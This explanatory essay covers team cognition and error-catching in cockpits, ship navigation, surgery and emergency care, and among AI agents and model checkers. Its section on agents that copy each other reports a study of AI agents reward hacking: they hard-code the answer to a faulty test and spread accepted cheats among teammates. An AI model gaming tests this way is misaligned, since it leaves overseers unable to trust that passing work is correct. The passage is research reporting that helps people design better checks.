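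Much of this is interpretation. The engineer's finger on the card shows where the engineer was looking, but not what the engineer expected, and this was one crew on one simulated flight. Still, the order of events is hard to explain if each person was attending only to their own job. The engineer restarted the list at a good moment because the engineer could hear that the captain was having difficulty.

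Newer airliners have no flight engineer, and computers do many of the calculations the engineer used to do. Hazlehurst argues that designers seldom understood what else the engineer contributed before they made such changes. A computer can calculate the flap setting without having any information about whether the captain has found the taxiway.

People's work can also be hidden from their teammates. Hazlehurst recounts an older simulation in which a crew had to dump fuel before landing. The flight engineer calculated a dumping time of four and a half minutes, about a third of what the airplane needed, and the captain accepted it without comment. After several interruptions, the crew landed 77,000 pounds overweight. The captain had heard the result but had not seen how the engineer reached it.

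### Surgeons and perfusionists

In many heart operations, a machine takes over from the heart and lungs while the surgeon works. A perfusionist runs the machine, and an anesthesiologist manages the patient's drugs and breathing. According to *Dynamic patterns of communication and workload during cardiac surgery* (2026), these people have to talk so much because the layout of the room limits their view of each other's actions and each has a job to concentrate on.

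Hazlehurst later studied heart surgery with two colleagues. Wilson, Daniel and colleagues (2023), in *A scoping review of distributed cognition in acute care clinical decision-making*, describe the study's aim as showing how coordination between people and equipment produces situation awareness (knowing what is going on around you) as a natural byproduct. On this view, the surgeon and perfusionist keep each other informed largely through the talk they already need to do their work.

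The study sorted this talk into six types. De Lind van Wijngaarden, Siregar and colleagues applied the scheme to heart bypass operations in Leiden, the Netherlands, in *Developing a quality standard for verbal communication during CABG procedures* (2019). They reworded its definition of problem solving and added requests for permission.

| Type of exchange | What it does | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
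| Direction | Orders an action that moves the work on | "Give the heparin." |
| Goal sharing | Tells others what to expect next | "We'll come off the machine in ten minutes." |
| Status | Gives everyone the same picture of the present | "The heparin is in." |
| Alert | Reports something abnormal or surprising | "The pressure is falling." |
| Explanation | Gives a reason for the present state | "That's because I'm lifting the heart." |
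| Problem solving | Works toward a fuller understanding | "Could the line be kinked?" |
| Permission | Asks for approval to move on | "Can I reduce the flow?" |

The Leiden team filmed six operations with three cameras and put a microphone near each group. The surgeons, perfusionists and anesthesiologists averaged 112 exchanges per operation that crossed from one group to another or called for an answer from a group. About 50 of these were status reports and 33 were directions. The surgeons started 58 percent of all exchanges and gave most of the directions, but all three groups volunteered status reports.

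Staff from the three groups then agreed on 64 events that someone should always announce. The person who most needs to know about an event can sometimes see it already. For example, the surgeon can see that the heart has stopped beating, but "the heart is still" is on the list for all three groups. When someone says it aloud, the perfusionist learns that the solution used to stop the heart has worked, and the surgeon knows that the perfusionist knows.

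Staff announced each event that applies to every operation in an average of only 4.4 of the six recordings. This suggests gaps in communication, although microphones can't pick up nonverbal signals such as nods. The sample was also small, and a single observer analyzed the videos.

Speakers addressed a colleague by name in 6.5 percent of the exchanges about critical events. De Lind van Wijngaarden and colleagues consider it safer to use names, which makes sense for an order that one person must carry out, but several people may need a status report. If the surgeon tells the room that the clamp is off, the anesthesiologist can prepare for the change in blood pressure even if the remark was mainly for the perfusionist.

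Outsiders find such talk hard to follow. *How to enrich team research in healthcare by considering five theoretical perspectives* includes a transcript of part of a heart operation in Göttingen, Germany. The surgeon asks for a value, the perfusionist repeats the request, the anesthesiologist answers "Forty-eight," and the surgeon confirms that this is right. Nobody gives a unit or says what the number measures. Speech recognition software could transcribe "forty-eight" perfectly, but it would still need information about what the team was measuring to interpret the number.

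Team members can sometimes cooperate without speaking. For example, a scrub nurse who knows the operation can watch the surgeon's hands and have the next instrument ready. A program that receives only audio from the operating room would not detect this cooperation.

### Emergency departments

In an emergency department, patients and staff are spread over many rooms, so a doctor can see and hear only a small part of the work. This part is the doctor's horizon of observation. Wilson and colleagues reviewed 37 studies that applied distributed cognition to urgent hospital care, and only three dealt with the horizon of observation.

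More recent work has at least recorded part of what a doctor can see. In *Using Video Ethnography and Stimulated Recall Interviews to Describe the Diagnostic Process* (Manojlovich, Cassady and colleagues, 2025), eleven senior physicians in the adult and children's emergency departments of one US hospital wore head cameras for about two hours each. The researchers later showed each physician about ten minutes of clips and asked what they had been thinking.

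The physicians said that interruptions from other clinicians and distance from their patients and colleagues made good communication harder. When the department was full, staff put less seriously ill patients on stretchers in the hallways. Some of these patients got worse and had to move to a room with more supplies. Distrust was another barrier, and several physicians made a point of getting to know new staff because they thought it would help later.

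Some doctors described making their thinking visible by writing out the full list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms, called a differential diagnosis. A colleague who reads only "pneumonia" can't tell whether the doctor considered a blood clot in the lung, but the full list would show this. The best medium for a message varied, and paper was sometimes faster than the electronic record for urgent results such as blood oxygen levels.

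Manojlovich, Cassady and colleagues (2026), in *Using “Own-Point-of-View” Video and Stimulated Recall to Reveal Physician Thought Processes*, give more detail about the method and its problems. Noise in the room sometimes drowned out everyone on the recording, so the researchers added another recorder after the fifth session. The study left out critically ill patients and therefore cannot show how a team follows events during a resuscitation. Because the researchers interviewed only the senior physicians, we learn what those physicians found helpful, but not what the nurses had noticed or whether any of the habits led to better diagnoses.

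### A program flies the drone

A software agent's work is much harder to follow than a human colleague's. When the 727 engineer put a finger on the checklist, anyone who turned around could see it. An agent may take hundreds of steps between two glances at a screen without any outward sign of what it will do next. It may also be unable to detect when the person who needs its message is busy.

*Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) describes a long project that put a software agent into a crew of three. The crew flies a simulated drone on 40-minute missions to photograph targets. The navigator plans the route and tells the pilot about the next target. The pilot controls the drone and agrees with the photographer on a height and speed that suit the camera. The photographer takes the picture and tells the other two whether it is good. No one can do this alone,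 and a late message at any stage delays the whole crew.

The US Air Force Research Laboratory built a program to take the pilot's place, using ACT-R, a computer model of how people remember things and learn skills. The program had about 2,400 rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words, and could handle misspelled messages. In 120 test runs with simple simulated partners, it averaged 889 points, while human pilots averaged 767. The comparison probably favors the program, since a simulated partner is less likely to phrase a request in an unexpected way.

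Cooke and colleagues predicted that the program would do better alone than in a team. They expected it to give and ask for information at the wrong times, interrupt badly, and fail to adjust to different teammates.

The researchers also had to replace the intercom used by earlier crews in the laboratory with typed messages, partly because the program handled text better than speech and partly because military control rooms were using more text. *Issues Relevant for Synthetic Teammate* (Cooke and Myers, 2013) reported differences between crews that spoke and crews that typed, especially because typed messages arrived with a lag. The all-human crews in the later comparison also typed, so they used a medium chosen partly to suit the software.

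*Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018) compared thirty crews. Ten had the program as pilot, ten had an inexperienced person, and ten had one of the experimenters, who knew the task well. The crews with the program matched those with an inexperienced pilot on the overall mission score but processed each target less efficiently. The crews with an experienced pilot did better than both on the other measures. With only ten crews of each type, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference in the mission score, and matching beginners would not be good enough for most safety-critical work.

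Part of the trouble was how crews shared information. Researchers call giving information before anyone asks "pushing" and asking for it "pulling". *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, a 2021 review, reports that crews with the software pilot pushed less. Effective crews in this task push more than they pull, which suggests that they anticipate what their teammates will need. If the pilot doesn't send the drone's height as soon as it is settled, the photographer has to ask and wait, which takes two messages instead of one and may happen again at the next target.

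The program itself may not have caused all of this. In another experiment, Cooke and Myers told some participants that their human pilot was a program and told others that the pilot was a person working remotely. Early observations suggested that people tended to ignore the supposed program, and that messages were terse. *The Impact of Perceived Autonomous Agents on Dynamic Team Behaviors*, by Demir, McNeese and Cooke, made the same comparison. This design changes what people believe about a teammate without introducing the limitations of real software. If people volunteer less to a teammate they think is a machine, better software alone won't fix the problem.

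Teams that included software had particular difficulty with unexpected events. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, an October 2026 review of research on crews that control aircraft from a distance, reports that these teams scored significantly lower on noticing and responding to such events together, and were more rigid when they had to reorganize. The review connects this with the software's failure to anticipate what teammates needed.

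### Language models as teammates

The drone pilot is an older kind of software. Current language models use language far better and can explain a decision in ordinary words if asked, but fluency does not guarantee common ground. *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 comparison in which language models checked or confirmed understanding less often than people did in similar conversations. The models seemed to presume that common ground already existed. Newer models may ask more questions, especially if instructed to.

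Lindley and colleagues at Microsoft Research followed two teams using AI agents in 2026 and also studied their own use of agents. One team analyzed biological data. Its human members and agents shared a store of notes, specifications and earlier work, but people didn't always check it for updates, and it did not highlight changes. Team members often passed each other agent-written code without the reasons behind it.

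The same team had a good way of finding disagreements before they caused trouble. An agent asked structured questions about the planned analysis, one at a time, while several members sat together and discussed the answers. Once, three people gave three different answers to the same question and found that they had less common ground than they had thought.

The other team researched machine learning and relied on regular meetings to stay aligned. Its members reported that agents increased how much code and analysis they produced, which widened the gap between what the team had made and what any one person understood. The drone crews with a software pilot had almost the opposite problem, because they volunteered too little information. The research team's agents delivered plenty of finished work but didn't explain enough about what had changed or why.

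The two sets of results are not directly comparable. McNeese and colleagues assigned crews to different pilots and measured the results, whereas Lindley and colleagues offer their cases as illustrations and did not test team performance. A research team can also wait until next week's meeting to discover a misunderstanding, but the drone's photographer has to find out sooner. A fair test would use a current language model as the pilot and count how often it gives the photographer the right information before being asked. A large vocabulary is not enough for this, because passing on information at the right moment requires some knowledge of the other person's task.

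### What an agent should announce

Teammates need to hear about some of an agent's actions, but every announcement takes attention away from something else. An agent that spoke once a minute during a three-hour operation would make 180 announcements, more than the exchanges de Lind van Wijngaarden and colleagues counted in an average bypass operation. *Dynamic patterns of communication and workload during cardiac surgery* warns that even people's talk can distract a team when it is unrelated to the patient.

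A simple way to think about it is to make an announcement to a particular person when

p × L > c

where p is the chance that the person will otherwise do the wrong thing, L is the harm that would follow, and c is the cost of the interruption. Nobody can measure these exactly, but the rule helps with comparisons. The chance of a mistake is lower if the person can already see what has happened. The cost depends on the moment, and was much higher for the 727's captain during the search for the taxiway than it would have been a minute earlier. The calculation also has to be done separately for each listener, since the same message may be vital to the navigator and useless to the helmsman.

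Take again the agent that replaces the *Palau*'s plotter. Most of the time nothing unusual happens.

| What the agent does | Who needs to know | How and when | Cost in attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plots a normal fix | Navigator | Lines on a chart everyone can see, without a sound | A glance at a time the navigator chooses |
| Ignores one of the bearings | Navigator, and the sailor who took it | A short message at once, with the reason | A few seconds, and perhaps a new sighting |
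| Prepares to rely on radar instead | Everyone who uses the fix | Aloud, before the change | A brief interruption for the whole team |
| Finds the ship too close to shallow water | Navigator and helmsman | Aloud, immediately | High, but clearly worth it |

The agent should announce a decision before carrying it out if the action is hard to undo or if other people will build on it. If the agent reports a switch to radar only afterward, the helmsman may already have turned. For routine steps a display is usually enough, but it should also show when the agent last received a bearing, so that the team can tell an agent that has stopped working from one with nothing to report.

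For information that affects several team members, a shared display is better than private messages, and the agent can also address by name the person who has to act. Private messages avoid interrupting everyone else, but three people can each receive the right information without knowing that the others have it.

Staff who do the work are in the best position to decide which events matter. The Leiden researchers found 68 events that came up in at least two of their recordings. Interviews with two members of each of the three groups added another 11, and the researchers then brought all six people together to decide which events were critical. A hospital that plans to let software adjust the heart-lung machine could use the same method to decide what the software must report. If only the perfusionists took part, the list would probably leave out events that the anesthesiologist needs to know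 about.

Timing is harder for software. The 727's engineer could hear that the captain was busy and wait a second before repeating the item. Software would need a microphone to do that, and the crew would have to accept a program listening to everything they said. A simpler solution is to save routine reports for natural breaks in the work. According to *Feeling better informed and more confident to speak up*, an October 2026 study of briefings during surgery, an operating team needs to hear about the current status, developments, possible problems and any change of strategy as the work goes on. An agent could report these at the end of each stage and interrupt only for an alert.

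Designers can sometimes make an agent's work visible so that the agent doesn't need to send a message. When the automatic throttle on a Boeing airliner changes the engine power, the levers between the pilots move. On modern Airbus airliners, the levers normally stay still while the computer adjusts the power, so the pilots have to get that information from their displays. Noticing a moving lever takes almost no attention, and a pilot with a hand on it can feel the engines slowing down while looking at the runway.

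## How teams catch errors

People who can see and hear each other's work can notice each other's errors. The navigation teams that Seifert and Hutchins observed on Navy ships made errors at a surprisingly high rate, but team members found and corrected virtually all of them. Someone who looked only at the finished positions would not have suspected how many errors the teams had made. The paper gives no totals, so "virtually all" is the observers' judgment, and it can't cover errors that both the team and the researchers missed.

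Seifert and Hutchins think errors in ship navigation are inevitable because sailors have to learn much of the job by doing it. Experienced people leave, beginners replace them, and a school can teach the individual skills but not the teamwork. The ship therefore needs accurate positions from a team that nearly always includes someone who is still learning.

### What it takes to notice an error

The recorder might hear a bearing of 175 degrees and write 157. To catch the error, someone needs access to it or to some sign of it, knowledge of how the work is done or what result to expect, and attention to spare. The sailor who took the bearing knows the right answer and can hear the error if the recorder reads the number back, but may already be looking for the next landmark.

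Seifert and Hutchins add a less obvious condition, which they call perspective. Sailors at the alidades often treated a bearing as just digits and missed errors they could have recognized by thinking of it as a direction. The plotter had to think about directions, and caught many bad bearings from the size of the triangle the bearings formed on the chart.

People caught other errors by watching their neighbors' work. Some ships also had an evaluator, a qualified navigator who did none of the calculations and checked how well the team's results matched the world outside. This took a skilled person away from the work, and the evaluator often found errors later than someone doing the work could have.

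The order in which sailors learned the jobs also helped. They started with taking bearings and moved on to plotting, the same order in which information passed through the team. A sailor who received a wrong number had therefore usually done the job that produced it, and could guess how the mistake had happened. Seifert and Hutchins doubt that anyone planned this order.

In one example, a ship lay directly west of its harbor at noon, and someone asked a novice how far west it could go and still be back by four. The novice marked off four hours of travel from the harbor entrance. If the ship was an hour out, it would reach that mark at three o'clock and get home at seven. A more experienced sailor saw the marks on the chart as the novice made them and objected. The right method is to take the four hours available, subtract the time needed to get home from the present position, and halve the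 remainder, so a ship an hour out can continue west for an hour and a half. The novice had solved a more familiar problem, and the experienced sailor had to recognize this to give a useful correction.

Heavy workloads are dangerous because they can increase the number of errors while leaving team members less attention for catching them.

### The arithmetic of a second check

If one checker misses 10 percent of errors, it is tempting to assume that two will miss only 1 percent. This is true only if their misses are unrelated. Let p be the share of errors that one checker misses, q the share that the other misses, and r the correlation between their misses. The share that gets past both is

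pq + r√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

The rate at which two checkers both miss an error is the sum of two parts. The first is the rate expected if their errors were independent. The second is the amount added when their errors are correlated, meaning that they tend to err on the same cases. This sum follows from the definition of correlation. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) applies it to language models that check the same claims.

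With 10,000 errors and two checkers who each miss 10 percent, the results are:

| Correlation (r) | Errors that both checkers miss | First checker's 1,000 misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 900 |
| 0.1 | 190 | 810 |
| 0.25 | 325 | 675 |
| 0.5 | 550 | 450 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0 |

Two checkers who work entirely separately can still tend to miss the same errors, because some errors are harder to spot than others. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 errors, 1,000 are hard to spot and each checker misses 55 percent of them, while each misses only 5 percent of the other 9,000. Each checker therefore misses 1,000 errors in all. Both will miss about 302 of the hard errors and 23 of the easy ones, which gives a correlation of 0.25 between their misses. More than nine-tenths of the errors that both miss are hard ones, so a third checker with the same weaknesses would help much less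 than the second did.

A less accurate second checker can be the better choice if its misses are less correlated with the first checker's. If the first checker misses 10 percent of 10,000 errors, adding a second that misses 20 percent independently leaves 200 undetected. Adding one that misses only 10 percent, but whose misses have a correlation of 0.25 with the first checker's, leaves 325. Accuracy still limits the damage, because two checkers can't both miss more errors than the more accurate one misses alone. In an example from Gorbett and colleagues, checkers with error rates of 10 and 5 percent are both wrong on 0.5 percent of cases if their errors are independent, and on as many as 5 percent if they overlap completely.

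The formula leaves out false alarms. If a team acts whenever either checker objects, it catches more errors but also has to deal with both checkers' false alarms. Breast screening has this problem, and it is where researchers have tested AI as a checker most thoroughly.

### AI in breast screening

European screening programs normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. The second reading is meant to catch cancers that the first reader misses, but it takes a lot of scarce specialists' time. In the Swedish MASAI trial, AI replaced part of this double reading. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports on almost 106,000 women randomly assigned to AI-supported screening or standard double reading.

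The program, Transpara, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious spots on the image. It flagged the riskiest 1 percent of examinations separately, and the radiologists had instructions to call the women in this group back unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

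| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44 percent fewer readings and found 29 percent more cancers per woman, with almost the same number of false alarms.

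The last row of the table gives interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening and before the next one or within two years. The row comes from the trial's final results, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, January 2026). There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The trial met its main aim of ruling out a rate more than 20 percent higher with AI. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announces fewer missed cancers, but chance could easily explain the difference of 11 cancers, since the data are compatible with anything from 35 percent fewer interval cancers with AI to 18 percent more.

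Sensitivity, the share of all these cancers that screening found, is stronger evidence of better checking. It was 80.5 percent with AI and 73.8 percent without, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But the AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening and only 11 fewer interval cancers, which are found between screenings. If the 76 extra cancers had been about to cause symptoms, interval cancers should have fallen by much more. Most of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening or, in some cases, never.

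Screening can save lives by finding cancers early, but it leads to needless treatment when it finds harmless ones. Many of the extra cancers in MASAI were small invasive tumors, and the trial found no increase in the lowest-grade cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue, which is reassuring. However, Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?* that none of the trial's three analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis. The next large test of AI-assisted screening is an English trial that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026).

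The MASAI trial also cannot show how well AI works as an independent checker. Radiologists could see the AI's risk score from the start, although they were supposed to keep its marks on the image hidden until they had finished their own reading. The AI also determined who got a second reading, so the trial can't separate the benefit of that choice from that of the scores or the marks.

In ScreenTrustCAD, another screening trial, two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*). A high enough AI score sent the case to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. Adding the AI as a third reader worked better than the usual reading. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, one radiologist and the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did, and the data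 ruled out a meaningful drop in detection.

*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a Norwegian study, helps estimate how often radiologists and AI miss the same cancers. The newer version of the program gave its top score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 44.5 percent of interval cancers, which the radiologists had not caught. If radiologists in Norway miss about as many cancers as radiologists in MASAI's standard group, these figures give a correlation a little above 0.5 between the radiologists' misses and the program's failures to give a top score. This rough estimate probably exaggerates the shared weakness, because some interval cancers were too small to see at screening or had not started to grow.

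The comparison with the older version may be more useful to a hospital. The upgrade raised the share of radiologist-detected cancers with the top score from 87.1 to 93.5 percent, but left the share of interval cancers with that score almost unchanged. The program had become better at finding cancers that radiologists already found. A hospital that wants a second checker should compare products on the cases its own staff missed, because higher overall accuracy may not help with those cases.

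### Language models that make the same mistake

Many companies use one language model to check another, which is inexpensive. But models from different companies often learn from similar text, so they may be less independent than two radiologists. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlap, especially when the models share a developer or a basic design, and that the overlap is greater among more accurate models. As models improve, each makes fewer errors, but another good model is more likely to make the same ones.

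*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave 15 models multiple-choice questions about law. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. Weak models in the vote probably explain some of that gap. But on 98.4 percent of questions, at least one model chose the right answer, and voting provided no way to identify which one.

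Forecasts show an even higher correlation. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions from three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while the paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The human figures come from other research, so the comparison is loose. Forecasters also share some error because outcomes are uncertain. If two of them reasonably give an event a 70 percent chance and it doesn't happen, both have the same error, but neither made a mistake that the other should have caught.

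Gorbett and colleagues tested whether AI models tend to make the same errors when checking statements. They had 15 publicly downloadable models judge whether each statement in a fixed set was true. They also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read a verdict from each model's internal activity. With one type of probe, the average error correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families. But both models accepted the same false statement almost as often when they came from different families (8.9 percent of false statements) as when they came from the same family (9.8 percent). With another type of probe, the rate was slightly higher for different families, at 8.9 percent compared with 8.4 percent.

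The formula explains why changing model families did so little. If each checker is wrong 10 percent of the time, lowering r by 0.1 reduces how often both are wrong by only 0.9 percentage points. The differences between pairs were much larger, with some pairs sharing errors on 0.5 percent of false statements and others on 29 percent. A buyer would usually gain more by choosing accurate models than by choosing models from different families. However, the test used short factual statements, and the result might be different for a patient's record.

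Adding more models has similar limits. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Kohli that nine leading models acting as judges gave only about as much information as two independent judges would. Under a standard formula, averaging n equally accurate judges is equivalent to averaging n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones, where r is the correlation between judges. Nine judges would be equivalent to two if r were about 0.44.

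Gorbett and colleagues also offer a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They ask each model separately about two statements, exactly one of which must be true, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. A model that accepts both is wrong about one, and two models that each accept both share an error. In a hospital, staff could ask each model separately whether a dose is above the safe limit and whether the dose is within the limit.

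In the paper's worked example, two models share 10 errors in 100 pairs of contradictory statements. In six cases they accept both statements, which the consistency test detects. In the other four they accept the false statement and reject the true one, which looks exactly like a confident correct answer. The test takes little effort and is worth using, but a model that has learned to be consistent can pass it and still be wrong.

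### Agents that copy each other

The models in those studies gave their answers separately. Agents on a shared project can also see each other's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested how this affects them, using 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

Each agent received a programming problem with one test whose expected answer was wrong, so correct code always failed that test. Agents were instructed not to write special code for the tests and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or it could report the fault, so any agent in a team could have acted as a check on the test. A cheating agent could, for example, write code that recognized the test's input and returned the expected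 wrong answer.

Only 7 percent of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' code, with a label showing whether the system had accepted it. When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94 percent of those who saw it cheated, compared with 4 percent when it contained only honest work. Once the system accepts one cheat, the other agents mostly repeat it, so a team of 16 such agents provides fewer than 16 independent chances to catch the faulty test.

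An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw it cheated anyway. On a ship, Seifert and Hutchins saw public corrections as a chance for everyone within earshot to learn. For these agents, a rejected cheat was also a working example of how to pass the test. The obvious remedy is to remove rejected code from the record, but Vaid has not yet tested this.

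Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbors and one planted agent always cheated. No submission carried an "accepted" label. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44 percent cheated, versus 2 percent of the others. After four rounds on the first problem, 30 percent of agents were cheating, compared with only 12 percent in networks where honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test.

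Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted a cheat. In smaller teams, 20 percent of warned agents cheated when the cheat had no label, and 82 percent did when the system had already accepted it. A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 percent. A system that lets agents build on each other's work should therefore finish its checks before it marks anything as accepted. Vaid recommends that these checks include tests the agents cannot see.

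These experiments have limits. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, every task was a programming problem, and most of the agents ran on one OpenAI model. The agents were also breaking a rule, which is different from honestly misreading a scan. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. However, Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so a buyer should test the specific model in its intended setup.

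### Making checks more independent

The surest way to make a second check independent is to base it on different evidence. If a sailor on the *Palau* takes a bearing on the wrong tower, a program that rereads the log can only confirm that the number is there. A bearing on another landmark can expose the mistake. So can a depth reading, which comes from a different instrument and should roughly match the depth on the chart. Similarly, if two pilots copied their speeds from the same card, comparing their speed markers won't reveal an error on the card.

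Different training data can help when two programs have to work from the same evidence, but buying from different companies does not guarantee that the data differ. A buyer can ask how many known errors both programs missed, a number that the formula predicts and that separate accuracy scores do not show. A hospital could also count the known errors missed by both a program and its own radiologists.

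Two checkers are also more likely to catch an error if each records a judgment before seeing the other's. A doctor who has already read a program's advice may lean toward it, and an agent that opens its teammates' code may copy it. A reviewing agent should get the original task and data, without the first agent's conclusion or any label marking the work as approved. The team can then record the reviewer's answer before comparing it with the first agent's. This takes extra time, so a team that has to fix its position every three minutes may only be able to do it for the most important decisions.

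Checkers who are kept too separate may miss errors, because people need some expectation of the right answer to notice a wrong one. Seifert and Hutchins suggested showing the sailors at the alidades the full 360-degree scale instead of only part of it, so that the sailors would think about directions and notice an implausible bearing. They also warned that knowing which readings are plausible might influence how a sailor reads the scale. For example, a sailor who knows roughly where the tower should be can tell that 157 is wrong, but may misread 175 as 157 if the plotter has just said "it should be about 157."

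## How a group settles on one interpretation

Confirmation bias is the tendency to favor evidence that agrees with what one already believes. A sailor who expects to read 157 may see 157. The bias can also affect how someone interprets a whole situation. If an officer sees a ship's lights at night and first thinks the ship is moving away, the officer will tend to interpret the next glimpse the same way, even if the ship is coming closer. In *The social organization of distributed cognition*, Hutchins (1991) used a computer simulation to study what happens to this bias when several people talk to each other, and he returned to the subject in *Cognition in the Wild*.

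### A simulated group

Each member of the simulated group is a small network of hypotheses. Every hypothesis has an activation, a number representing how strongly the member accepts it. Hypotheses that support each other raise each other's activation, and hypotheses that exclude each other lower it. The activations change until the network settles, and the final pattern is the member's interpretation.

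Hutchins modeled each member of a group as a network of linked hypotheses. Members could differ in how their hypotheses were linked, what evidence they could get, and what they believed at the start. Hutchins found that when members did not communicate, these differences easily led them to different interpretations. He then connected the networks so that a highly active hypothesis in one raised the activation of the same hypothesis in the others. The strength of these connections represented how persuasive the members were.

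The arithmetic is easy to follow in a later model that works on the same principle. Smart, in *Studying the Impact of Minority Views in a Computational Model*, took the update rule from the psychologists Schultz and Lepper, not from Hutchins. In each round, the computer adds up everything that pushes a hypothesis up or down:

net = r × (Σ w × a_linked + e + Σ W × a_others)

Here a_linked is the activation of each linked hypothesis in the same member, and w is 0.5 if the two support each other and −0.5 if they exclude each other. The activation of the same hypothesis in each other member is a_others, W is that member's persuasiveness, and r, which Smart set at 0.5, controls how easily beliefs change. Smart supplied evidence only through the starting activations, so the term e is an addition here to represent evidence that arrives later. The new activation is then

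a + net × (1 − a) if net is positive, or a + net × a if net is negative

which keeps it between 0 and 1.

Suppose an officer accepts "moving away" at 0.6 and "coming closer" at 0.2, and then gets steady evidence worth 0.4 that the ship is coming closer. If the officer is alone, the net push on "coming closer" in the first round is 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.05, which raises it from 0.2 to 0.24. "Moving away" drops to 0.57, and by the fifth round "coming closer" is ahead.

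If three colleagues join who are certain that the ship is moving away and never change their minds, the result after ten rounds depends on how persuasive they are, even though the evidence is the same as before.

| Persuasiveness of each colleague | "Moving away" | "Coming closer" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| 0.2 | 0.97 | 0.22 |

Colleagues who are certain but offer no evidence of their own delay the officer's change of mind and, if they are persuasive enough, prevent it. The activation of "coming closer" can rise only while the evidence for it is greater than half the activation of "moving away." With the most persuasive colleagues, "moving away" passes 0.8 in the third round, and from then on evidence of 0.4 cannot raise "coming closer."

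Hutchins ran his simulation repeatedly, increasing persuasiveness each time. Groups of members quickly settled on one or the other of the available interpretations and then responded only a little to further evidence. He concluded that more communication is not always better, and that a "megamind" made by closely connecting many minds would have worse confirmation bias than any individual. When asked whether real people ever communicate richly enough for this to happen, he answered "Perhaps." He also cited a 1982 experiment by Buckhout in which witnesses to a crime worked as a group to describe the suspect. Their descriptions were more complete than individual ones but contained significantly more false details.

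### Who hears whom

Many groups settle disagreements by giving one person the authority to decide. This wastes the other members' thinking if their views never reach that person. Hutchins describes a ship collision in which someone in the group had the correct interpretation, but the person in charge never received it.

He also simulated a group in which the person in charge hears from all the others, who do not hear from each other. That person's network followed the overall weight of the others' views and could even switch interpretations as theirs changed. This arrangement is useful because it preserves different interpretations until someone has compared them. It still depends on the others having reasonable views and being persuasive enough for the person in charge to listen.

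Open communication sometimes helped in Smart's own simulations. Twenty networks had to decide whether an animal was a cat or a bird from features such as fur and feathers. Fifteen received weak evidence for a bird and five received evidence for a cat. When the evidence for a cat was also weak, the five had the least influence in groups where every member was connected to every other. When it was five times as strong as the evidence for a bird, they had the most influence in those same groups. Open discussion can therefore suppress a minority view based on weak evidence, but it can also spread a good observation that only a few people made. However, all the evidence in these runs came at the start, so they don't test what Hutchins found about evidence that arrives late.

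Members of these simulated groups can pass on how strongly they believe something but cannot explain why. A real officer can say which lights are visible and from where, and the others can go and look. People can also ask questions, or decide to slow the ship until they know more. Smart gave all the networks the same background knowledge. In *A Constraint Satisfaction Model of Collective Sensemaking*, Smart, Sycara and Klapiscak list trust, confidence, misunderstanding and deception among the influences that researchers could still study with the model.

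Simulations allow experiments that are impossible with people. As Zollman (2025) points out in a review of such work, researchers cannot remove volunteers' confirmation bias to see how a group behaves without it. Simulations show how a group could become stuck, but researchers need experiments with people to find out how often this happens and how persuasive a particular adviser is.

### Advice from a machine

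An AI program that suggests diagnoses throughout a hospital is like a member of the group who is connected to everyone. If two doctors consult it separately and then agree, they may seem to have confirmed each other's judgment, even though both got the idea from the program. Their errors will be correlated, so the second opinion will catch fewer of them than an independent one would.

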